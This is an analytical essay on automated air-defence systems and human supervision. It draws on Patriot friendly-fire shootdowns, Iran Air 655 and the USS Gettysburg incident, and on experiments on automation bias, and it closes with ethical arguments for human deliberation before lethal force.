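The formula assumes that every shot works and that every missile left alone kills the whole crew. If the interceptor stopped only two missiles in three, a shot at a real missile would save 200 lives on average instead of 300, and the threshold would rise to 33 per cent. The formula also gives a passenger's life the same weight as a sailor's. Doubling the weight given to sailors would lower the threshold to 14 per cent. The formula covers only firing and holding fire, but a crew with enough time could also wait for another reading.

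Designers and commanders estimate beforehand how common real threats will be and how bad each kind of mistake would be, because nobody does this arithmetic while a missile is coming in. They build these estimates into the software limits, the choice of operating mode and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may fire. Conditions can then change faster than the settings. Suppose a captain reasonably switches to automatic fire during the attack in the table. An hour later the raid is over, the force's own aircraft are coming home, and only 1 track in 1,000 is hostile. The share of alarms that are correct has fallen from two in three to one in eleven, but the system will keep firing in response to them until somebody changes the mode.

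### Patriot's automatic mode before 2003

The history of Patriot's automatic mode shows this happening over decades. An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Little else would be flying there, and a missed warhead could destroy a city. In the formula, p would be high and M enormous, so it made sense to fire at nearly everything.

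Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly and civilian traffic. Hawley's early studies found its algorithms too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part in every step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses on friendly aircraft, but none was shot down, and the Army grew more confident in the mode. Hawley warned against relying on it in a 1992 paper but, by his account, persuaded no one. An officer on the team that investigated the 2003 accidents later told Hawley that he had predicted all of it in that paper.

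Conditions in 2003 were very different from Safeguard's. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in 30 days. It judged eight of the intercepts successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles did damage.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in those 41,000 flights, a far lower rate of false alarms than the 1 per cent in the worked example. But because there were so few real missiles to shoot at, these mistakes made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable.

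### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

A British Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery detected it. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, so the battery itself appeared to be the target. The Patriot crew saw the missile symbol coming directly towards them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

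According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, the Royal Air Force inquiry found that the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because its programmers had tried to cover the many types available worldwide. A friendly Tornado descending to land fitted that description. In the inquiry's view, the description should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. This is another example of the trade-off between misses and false alarms, since a narrower description is less likely to match a friendly jet but more likely to miss a real missile. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions no shot at a real anti-radiation missile in that war.

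Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that, with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane. He was right that hostile aircraft were unlikely. But the computer had labelled the aircraft a missile, and the crew did not believe they were firing at an aeroplane, so an order to spare all aircraft would not have protected it.

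The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. They could follow the procedure for aircraft without working IFF only if they knew about the fault. The battery could query the encrypted mode of IFF but did not have the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

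Silence in reply to an IFF query was weak evidence in any case. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted mode performed very poorly and that many training exercises had already shown this. Suppose, for illustration, that one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer and no enemy missile ever answers. Silence then makes the odds of a missile 20 times higher. But with nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights, there would still be about 230 silent friendly flights for every missile. The rest of the evidence has to come from the flight profile, which in this case was broadly defined.

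According to the Ministry, the crew launched the missile themselves, so this was not strictly a reflex response, although the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in that war as largely automatic. The crew had about a minute, roughly what the slow missile in the earlier ship example leaves a person, which is enough time to ask a question. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules.

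### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had the crews put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone made a launcher ready.

Eleven days later a ballistic missile track appeared, though there was no missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and a ready launcher was the last condition for firing, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own radar seeker near the point where it is predicted to meet its target.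 There the seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was 30, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004).

Central Command gave a different version. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the headquarters then wrongly designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Hawley did not lead an inquiry into the cause, but the Army asked his laboratory to study the human side of both accidents, and his account explains why a hit-to-kill missile reached an aircraft. In both versions, the crews' screens showed a missile that did not exist.

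The system fired automatically in this case, just after a person gave an order without realising it would trigger a launch. Commanders had added this step as a safeguard, so that the system could not fire without the order. But because the order seemed only to prepare the system, a tired or hurried officer could give it without noticing that it removed the last check on firing. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The wider question of who is responsible for such a shot is part of the argument about advance judgement.

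### What the Army and the RAF changed

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force first barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. In the terms of the formula, commanders had raised the threshold from too low to nearly out of reach, which was safe because the base rate had fallen to almost nothing.

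Later changes were more selective. The Army added oversight to the chain of command that approves a launch, put cases like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators how to question a label. An Army briefing from July 2003, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), had admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' awareness of other air traffic. Hawley, who considered an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice, complained in 2017 that the Army had still not made the training substantially longer.

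The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the equipment could fail. The Defense Science Board asked for repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator control over Patriot's major actions. Most of these measures improve the information Patriot receives, and only the increase in operator control gives people more say over what it does.

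### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had an early version of the Aegis combat system. An analyst named Wills told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the people at the displays believed they were watching an F-14 fighter descend to attack them.

Navy investigators later found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing. The crew of the Vincennes had misread correct measurements, unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, which had believed a wrong label. The Vincennes crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an attack from the air. Wills concluded that what appears on a screen can be misleading, and the display did contribute to the error. It did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending,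 so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in the middle of a fight.

The captain authorised the firing, so the disaster counts against the view that a human decision before each shot is enough to prevent such mistakes. It counts equally against the view that the machine should have fired by itself. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft approaching the ship would have hit an airliner whether or not it was climbing.

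### A cruiser in the Red Sea, December 2024

The closest recent parallel came on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two interceptor missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces had launched drones and anti-ship missiles at the ships that night. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports, citing the Navy's investigation, that the Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. The jet's two airmen watched the interceptor turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second interceptor passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet.

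The ship's IFF and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing on and off for weeks, and the watchstanders did not know that IFF was down that night. The crew had reduced the coverage of the main radar while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew therefore underestimated the chance that any track was friendly before they looked at the screen, and an unknown track heading for the carrier would look hostile almost by elimination.

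The captain decided to shoot, so this was not automatic fire either. Investigators found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that his team had failed to help him regain his grasp of the situation. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute. An order would have had to come between the launches to keep the second crew out of danger.

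The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* noted that the Gettysburg had far better sensors and networks than the Vincennes had in 1988, which made the accident more puzzling. The investigation partly explains it. Better networks help only while they work, and people used to them may take a missing "friendly" label as evidence about the aircraft when it actually reflects a problem with the network.

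The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives the lack of joint training as one cause and the crew's failure to challenge the captain forcefully enough as another. The Navy found that the IFF software fault affected other ships too. It has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

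### The war with Iran, 2026

Three US F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait on the third day of the war, and all six crew members survived. The US military's first statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could suggest a missile battery in automatic mode. Within a day or two, people familiar with the case told reporters that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible instead. By May, a Congressional Research Service report listed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 as responsible, according to Military Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026).

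On that account, a pilot fired, and was close enough to see the target. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* calls this bizarre, since a mistake at long range would be easier to believe. A former US fighter pilot described the usual procedure in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A pilot queries the other aircraft's IFF and, if no friendly reply comes, goes to look at it. Even then, a silent aircraft is not a target until it shows hostile intent. Two Iranian F-5s may have added to the confusion. Their pilots said on Iranian state television in June that they had been attacking a US base in Kuwait at the time (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). They had an obvious interest in claiming credit, but if they were there, the Kuwaitis were right to think that some of the aircraft overhead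 were hostile.

On 4 December 2026, a US aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and US forces. The pilot ejected safely. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports only Central Command's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting", so it is too early to say what the crew saw or how much of the engagement was automated.

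The F/A-18 shoot-down in 2003 is the only one of these in which a machine is known to have fired by itself. In most of the others, a person fired after a false label, a missing label or a misreading. These cases do not show that automatic fire is safer, because nobody has published how many shots each mode has fired or how often an operator stopped a bad one. But they suggest that requiring a human decision before each launch will not prevent many mistakes if the person gets the same faulty information as the machine. Psychologists who study people's readiness to accept such information call it automation bias.

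### What learned classifiers change

A learned classifier is a machine-learning program that does the labelling step. Engineers give it many correctly labelled tracks or images, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The program can pick up differences that no engineer would have thought to write down, such as the faint flicker that a drone's propellers add to a radar echo and a bird's wings do not.

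Better recognition can change what a crew ought to do. Suppose a learned classifier still catches 99 per cent of hostile tracks but raises a false alarm for only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, down from 1 per cent. On the quiet patrol, an alarm would be right about half the time instead of 9 per cent of the time. That is above the 25 per cent threshold, so a crew that should have held fire with the old equipment should now shoot.

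The 0.1 per cent rate comes from tests and holds only for tracks like those in the tests. If a new type of civilian drone comes into use, or the weather differs from that in the training data, the rate may return to 1 per cent without any sign on the screen. The ship would then keep firing on alarms that are wrong ten times in eleven. Written rules can also fail in unexpected conditions, as Patriot's did when it shot down the Tornado. But the RAF's investigators could read Patriot's criteria, see that they were too broad and say what would have been better. A learned classifier may have millions of internal numbers and no written rule for identifying an anti-radiation missile, so investigators, and engineers looking for faults beforehand, have much less they can read.

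In a 2010 letter to Armed Forces Journal, *Appropriate autonomy*, Scharre wrote that as the decision process becomes more complex, it gets harder to predict which malfunctions will appear in the real world. He was writing about systems such as Patriot and Aegis, before learned classifiers were common in weapons, so the problem they pose is one of degree.

In *Trust in the Machine* (2019), US Navy commander Christi Montgomery argues more hopefully that AI could improve both a ship's self-defence and its ability to spare civilians, above all when time is short and human judgement is at its worst. The Vincennes case supports this, since software that reported that the airliner was climbing might have saved 290 people. But Montgomery says the benefit depends on trust, and that people can trust a machine only if its actions are predictable and they can trace how it reached them. Learned classifiers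 tend to be weakest in these respects.

Testing can make up for some of this, but finding rare errors takes a lot of it. Patriot's rate in 2003, about one mistaken shot per 20,000 friendly flights, was unacceptable. To be 95 per cent confident that a classifier does better, engineers would need about 60,000 independent test flights without a mistake, more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign. Simulation can provide that many, but only for situations that somebody thought to simulate. When a mistake turns up, engineers add the case to the training data and retrain the classifier, because they cannot just narrow one criterion, as the RAF wanted for Patriot. Retraining may also change how it classifies other tracks, so much of the testing has to be repeated.

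## What a human supervisor can do in the time that is left

Testing cannot find every mistake a classifier will make, so armed forces usually have a person watch the system and stop it if it is about to fire at the wrong thing. This person may have only seconds to decide, and the machine has already classified the object. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, add that the bias can persist even when contradictory information is in plain view.

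### Sharkey's five levels of control

Sharkey classifies weapons into five levels by what a person contributes to the choice of target. He adapted the levels from older research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | Acceptable if there is time to deliberate |
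| 3 | Must approve a target that the program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the program's attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Nothing, as the program selects the target and attacks | Unacceptable |

At level 1, the commander takes an active part in the attack and knows the situation around the target at the time. They can react to changes, have time to consider whether the attack is necessary and whom it might harm, and can call it off quickly. Sharkey treats these as the conditions for meaningful human control. Level 2 may meet them, but he warns that people tend to accept the first target on a ranked list unless they have the time and attention to consider the others.

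Levels 3 and 4 correspond to the approval and supervised modes of air defence systems such as Patriot. At level 3, the weapon fires only if the operator approves the computer's choice. Sharkey rejects this because operators come to trust that choice and stop looking for reasons to doubt it. At level 4, the weapon fires unless the operator vetoes the attack within a short time. The deadline makes the problem worse, and Sharkey thinks that firing by default undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

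Both objections rest on four failings that Sharkey attributes to fast reasoning. People who reason quickly suppress doubt, so they treat a possible target as a legitimate one. They invent causes and intentions to connect the fragments of information they have. They tend to believe a suggestion and then notice whatever confirms it. They also build their story from the evidence in front of them without asking what is missing. In Sharkey's example of this last failing, a man firing a rifle looks like a hostile fighter until the observer takes a quick look around and sees the wolf hunting the man's goats. An operator watching a silent aircraft approach may forget to ask whether the identification equipment is working.

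The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 are poor examples of errors caused by the demand for a fast veto, though Sharkey cites them as such. The crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute, and the launch at the F/A-18 followed a misunderstood order. His general argument doesn't depend on these cases, but it has a large gap because he states his conditions for weapons in general without weighing the danger of holding fire. A crew with 17 seconds before a missile gets too close cannot deliberate as he requires, and they may die if nobody fires.

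### How often people follow wrong advice

Sharkey's evidence against approval comes from an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings on redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain report that they gave 64 students about an hour and a half of training, then had each choose missiles for newly discovered targets in two trials. The students worked from a printed mock-up of the screen. One version showed only missile data, and the other also marked the computer's suggestions with icons.

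According to Sharkey, people given the computer's recommendations chose significantly less accurately when the recommendations were wrong. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that more automation does not necessarily improve performance, and kept automation to a minimum for this decision. Their participants were students. The recommendations were on paper and could not launch anything automatically, so the experiment tested how people use advice but not how they use a veto.

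*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

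Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the first experiment who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. In the easier rounds, where they could check the answer for themselves, members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 per cent of all trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Those trials include the ones in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, about 18 per cent of the public and 8 per cent of cadets followed it, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

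The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for efforts to train better supervisors, but the comparison cannot show that military training made the difference, because the cadets already knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the public did.

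Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would be a serious problem for a crew relying on good software. The figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who sensibly kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 45 per cent of rounds, about 1,580 trials would include advice, whether or not it agreed with the first answer, and the analysis has 1,592.

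People defer much more when they cannot check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer and decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

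When the robot disagreed with their identification, people reversed it in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3 per cent in the second (423 participants). Across all cases of disagreement, their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. The robot had told them beforehand that it could make mistakes. Still, taking a second opinion was understandable for people who were unsure of their memory and never learned which answers had been right.

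An air defence operator has only an icon on the screen and little to check the machine's label against. The operator may therefore be closer to the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study than to the cadets, who could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook and colleagues stress, however, that their task does not resemble military target identification.

Participants in a field study of military dilemmas, *Robots in the moral loop*, were more sceptical. They often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none reported following it blindly. But the robot gave moral advice, which people may trust less than a machine's reading of a radar track. People who rely too much on a machine also may not notice that they are doing so.

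### What time pressure changes

None of these experiments isolates the effect of having less time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) isolated it in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They asked 129 adults whether two photographs showed the same person, and removed the photographs after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition program, and then answered again. They knew that the program was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

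After viewing for 2 seconds, people changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of trials, compared with 14.8 per cent after 10 seconds. The changes mostly helped, raising overall accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, with a larger gain after 2 seconds than after 10. But when the program was wrong, people replaced a correct answer with its incorrect one in 138 of 774 trials, or 18 per cent. They did so a third of the time when their first answer was a guess, but only 7 per cent of the time when they had felt certain.

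It is unclear whether hurry makes people accept more of a program's errors. In a study by Hua and colleagues, on the pairs the program got wrong, its verdict reduced people's accuracy by 44 per cent after 2 seconds' viewing and by 31 per cent after 10, but the difference was not statistically significant. The program made only two errors at each time limit, too few to settle the question. The study also limited only how long participants could view each pair, not how long they could take to answer.

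Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger because the experts gave the AI's figure more weight. In the earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues review, one study found more reliance on automation under time limits and another found less.

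Hurried people plausibly rely more on the machine because they know less themselves. This works well when the machine is usually right, but it fails in the cases where the machine is wrong, which are the ones the supervisor is there to catch. Supervisors can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. Even with the program's help, Hua's participants were less accurate than the program alone, because they missed its errors and rejected some of its correct verdicts.

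*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of available actions affects a supervisor. The 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten critical situations and had seven seconds each time to pick an action or reject all of them. Software left six, four, two or one of the actions available. People with one available action chose faster and more accurately, but felt less responsible if the drone crashed. They could reject the action, but this would not have saved the drone, and they did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues regard oversight based on such "pseudo-choices" as ineffective. Every group had seven seconds, so the experiment does not show what a shorter limit would do.

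No experiment described here tested trained operators who had only seconds to stop a weapon from firing automatically and who risked a missile strike if they stopped it by mistake. In the aircraft, robot, face-matching and pathology experiments, participants also made their own judgement before they saw the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that deliberating before a recommendation appears could reduce over-reliance, so these designs may have partly protected participants. An air defence operator usually sees the track and its label together. Real crews might do better than the volunteers because they have more training, or worse because they are frightened and tired.

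An operator who does not veto a shot is also failing to act. Kahn and colleagues could not measure this kind of failure because their participants only responded to advice, but they cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. If operators feel the same way, they may find it easier to let a doubtful shot go ahead than to stop it and risk the ship. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on using civilian research in defence, describes meaningful human control as "not yet a validated interface". It sets 2029–2030 as the target for testing override and abort controls with real operators in realistic conditions.

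### From operating to supervising

Evidence from real air defence is less controlled but more directly relevant. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued automatic features in 28 air defence systems and studied the human role in several shoot-downs, including those by the USS Vincennes and by Patriot missile systems. They found that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator may have little to do for hours, then have seconds to judge whether a classification based on several sensors is wrong.

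Bode and Watts argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets, where it is weak, and what is happening around them, and can question the system's choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short of each requirement. But Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases from disasters, so the cases cannot show how often supervisors prevent one, and a stopped shot usually leaves no wreckage to investigate.

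The more reliable an automated system is, the less practice its supervisors get at catching its mistakes. Suppose a system mistakes one harmless aircraft in 20,000 for a missile, and an operator sees 50 harmless aircraft per shift. The operator will see such a mistake about once every 400 shifts, or once every 800 if engineers halve the error rate. The operator will then have to recognise the mistake at once, after hundreds of shifts in which trusting the system was right.

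Cummings and Guerlain list complacency and declining skill among the known drawbacks of automation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) cites work from 1997 showing that the vigilance that supervision depends on decays. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

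Experience doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. The difference may be that the pathologists had spent years making the judgement themselves, while the pilots had spent years with automation that rarely failed. If so, air defence crews need practice at identifying aircraft without the machine's label, and exercises in which instructors insert false labels without warning.

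### Approval in name only

A large number of targets can weaken human control even when no single target is urgent. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief on the war in Ukraine warns that armed forces may keep an approval step in name after the volume and pace of work have made real review impossible. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide which weapons to use, but the article raises the question of when exhausted analysts begin to approve recommendations they cannot properly assess.

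Twelve thousand assets a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. A single analyst could not keep up with that for long, but ten on duty at all times would have more than eight minutes for each asset. The article gives neither the number of reviewers nor their error rate, so it shows how review could become a formality, but not that it has.

It also says that such rubber-stamping has already occurred in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues dispute part of the evidence for this. They write that early reports that operators had only seconds to judge targets from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important human decision was how much confidence to require, and a more attentive operator at the final step could have done little about it.

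Avengers helps to find targets to attack, so the shortage of time is largely the army's choice. If analysts cannot review a target properly, commanders can often leave it alone or assign more analysts. Defenders under drone attack do not have that freedom. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to detect and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for each one in a saturation attack could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths. With Octopus, it is at least clear that nobody approves each interception, whereas an approval button that operators press without thinking can make officers believe that somebody has checked.

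### What a supervisor can still do

An article defending automatic weapons on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that in fast engagements people are too slow either to approve each shot or to catch the machine's mistakes. Crews using the automatic mode of Aegis still monitor it and intervene if it seems to malfunction, but they know they may be too late. The article therefore places most emphasis on setting rules beforehand and training operators to decide when to turn the automatic mode on and off. If there is time, a supervisor who cannot stop the first shot may still prevent a second, or change the mode before the next attack.

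With more than about 20 seconds, training and interface design can help a great deal. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best protection against automation bias is a design that gets people to check the machine's answer independently. An operator with 65 seconds can compare a track with a flight plan or call another ship. Designers can also divide the work, as Cummings and Guerlain proposed for the Tomahawk. The computer would discard missiles with too little fuel or the wrong warhead, and a person would choose among the rest. Sharkey's blanket rejection of human approval seems too strong when there is this much time, since the cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received even with no more than 10 seconds for each aircraft.

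When the supervisor has between about 3 and 20 seconds left, a veto may do good or harm, depending on how well the supervisor uses it. In the earlier worked example, a system raised 99 correct and 999 false alarms on a quiet patrol, and 1,980 correct and 980 false ones during an attack. Suppose it would fire in response to every alarm unless the supervisor stopped it. A careful supervisor stops 60 per cent of the mistaken shots and a hurried one only 20 per cent, but both also stop 10 per cent of the correct shots. As before, an airliner carries 100 people and a ship 300.

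| | Quiet patrol, careful supervisor | Attack, careful supervisor | Attack, hurried supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken shots stopped | 599 | 588 | 196 |
| Real missiles let through | 10 | 198 | 198 |
| Lives saved for each life lost | about 20 | about 1 | about 0.3 |

These success rates are invented, because nobody has published real ones for air defence crews. But the example shows that the same veto can be very valuable on a quiet patrol and useless or worse during an attack. On the quiet patrol, even the hurried supervisor would save about seven lives for each one lost. Unfortunately, operators are also most likely to lose concentration on quiet patrols.

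Operators can veto faster if they are trained to stop the weapon when they see one of a few definite signs, such as a track inside the corridor reserved for returning aircraft. This should help when the software lacks that information. But an operator who responds to fixed signs is applying a rule much as the machine does, and engineers could often build the same rule into the system. A person adds most by noticing something the rules don't cover, and that usually takes longer.

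With less than about 3 seconds before firing, the supervisor can do nothing useful about the first shot. The supervisor can stop a second shot only if the gap between shots is long enough and someone realises in time that the first was a mistake. On the Gettysburg, the order to cease fire came minutes after both missiles had left, so a separate cease-fire control would not have helped unless somebody had used it much sooner. Crews could rehearse stopping all fire as soon as a friendly pilot calls for it and investigating afterwards, though they could lose the ship if they paused during a real attack.

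The power to change modes is more useful because commanders can often use it between attacks, with minutes or hours to think. They can take a ship's guns out of automatic mode when the raid is over and their own aircraft are returning, or switch off a vehicle's protection system before soldiers gather beside it. They first need to notice that conditions have changed, which is easier if someone other than the person watching individual tracks reviews the mode. The command also has to reach the weapon. For remotely operated systems, the white paper on defence research warns that tests of an override must use the communications available in operations, because an enemy may have cut the link.

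## What is lost when nobody deliberates

When a weapon fires too fast for a person to veto the shot, nobody has considered the particular case beforehand. Some philosophers and lawyers think this is wrong in itself when the weapon kills people, even if it hits the right people. They mostly have in mind weapons that hunt people, and it is not obvious how much of their argument applies to a gun that shoots at missiles.

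### The case for a human decision

In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) starts from the assumption, which he finds in most legal and moral codes, that a human should make the decision when a life is at stake. Even if autonomous weapons could obey the law of war and would save lives on average, he writes, it might still be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. If it is, he argues, no degree of technical competence could justify using them. He applies this to enemy fighters as well as civilians.

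This rests on the belief that a human being "somewhere" has to take the decision to use lethal force, and so accept responsibility for each life lost. Heyns argues that handing the decision to a machine dehumanises war further and rules out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". A crew with two seconds per missile cannot deliberate about each one, so with that qualification his argument does not seem to require it of them. But he makes no such exception to the demand that a human somewhere decide and accept responsibility.

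The philosopher Peter Asaro takes a stricter view in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He argues that nobody may delegate to an automated process the authority to start using lethal force, and he wants a treaty to require "an informed and considered human decision" in every use of force that takes lives. In his view, including a person in the process is enough only if that person has training, good information and time to deliberate, and is accountable for the result. He writes that someone who has to approve targets rapidly from a list on a screen may be "no better than an automaton".

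Asaro believes that the law of war already requires human deliberation, because applying the law takes interpretation. For example, Red Cross guidelines set three tests for when civilians lose their protection by taking part in the fighting. The act must be likely to do enough harm, must do it directly, and must be meant to support one side against another. Somebody applying these tests has to understand the tactical situation and what the civilian intends. Asaro concludes that the law gives combatants a duty to think about the lives their actions could take, and that a program cannot carry out this duty for them. But he lists reactive armour and defences against ballistic missiles among the borderline cases that a treaty might exempt. Whether they deserve an exemption depends on what deliberation is supposed to achieve.

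### What deliberation is for

Heyns and Asaro expect deliberation to bring fewer mistakes, respect for the person killed, and someone who bears responsibility for the decision. A weapon could provide one of these without the others. A very accurate machine might make fewer mistakes than any soldier and still kill people without anyone having decided to.

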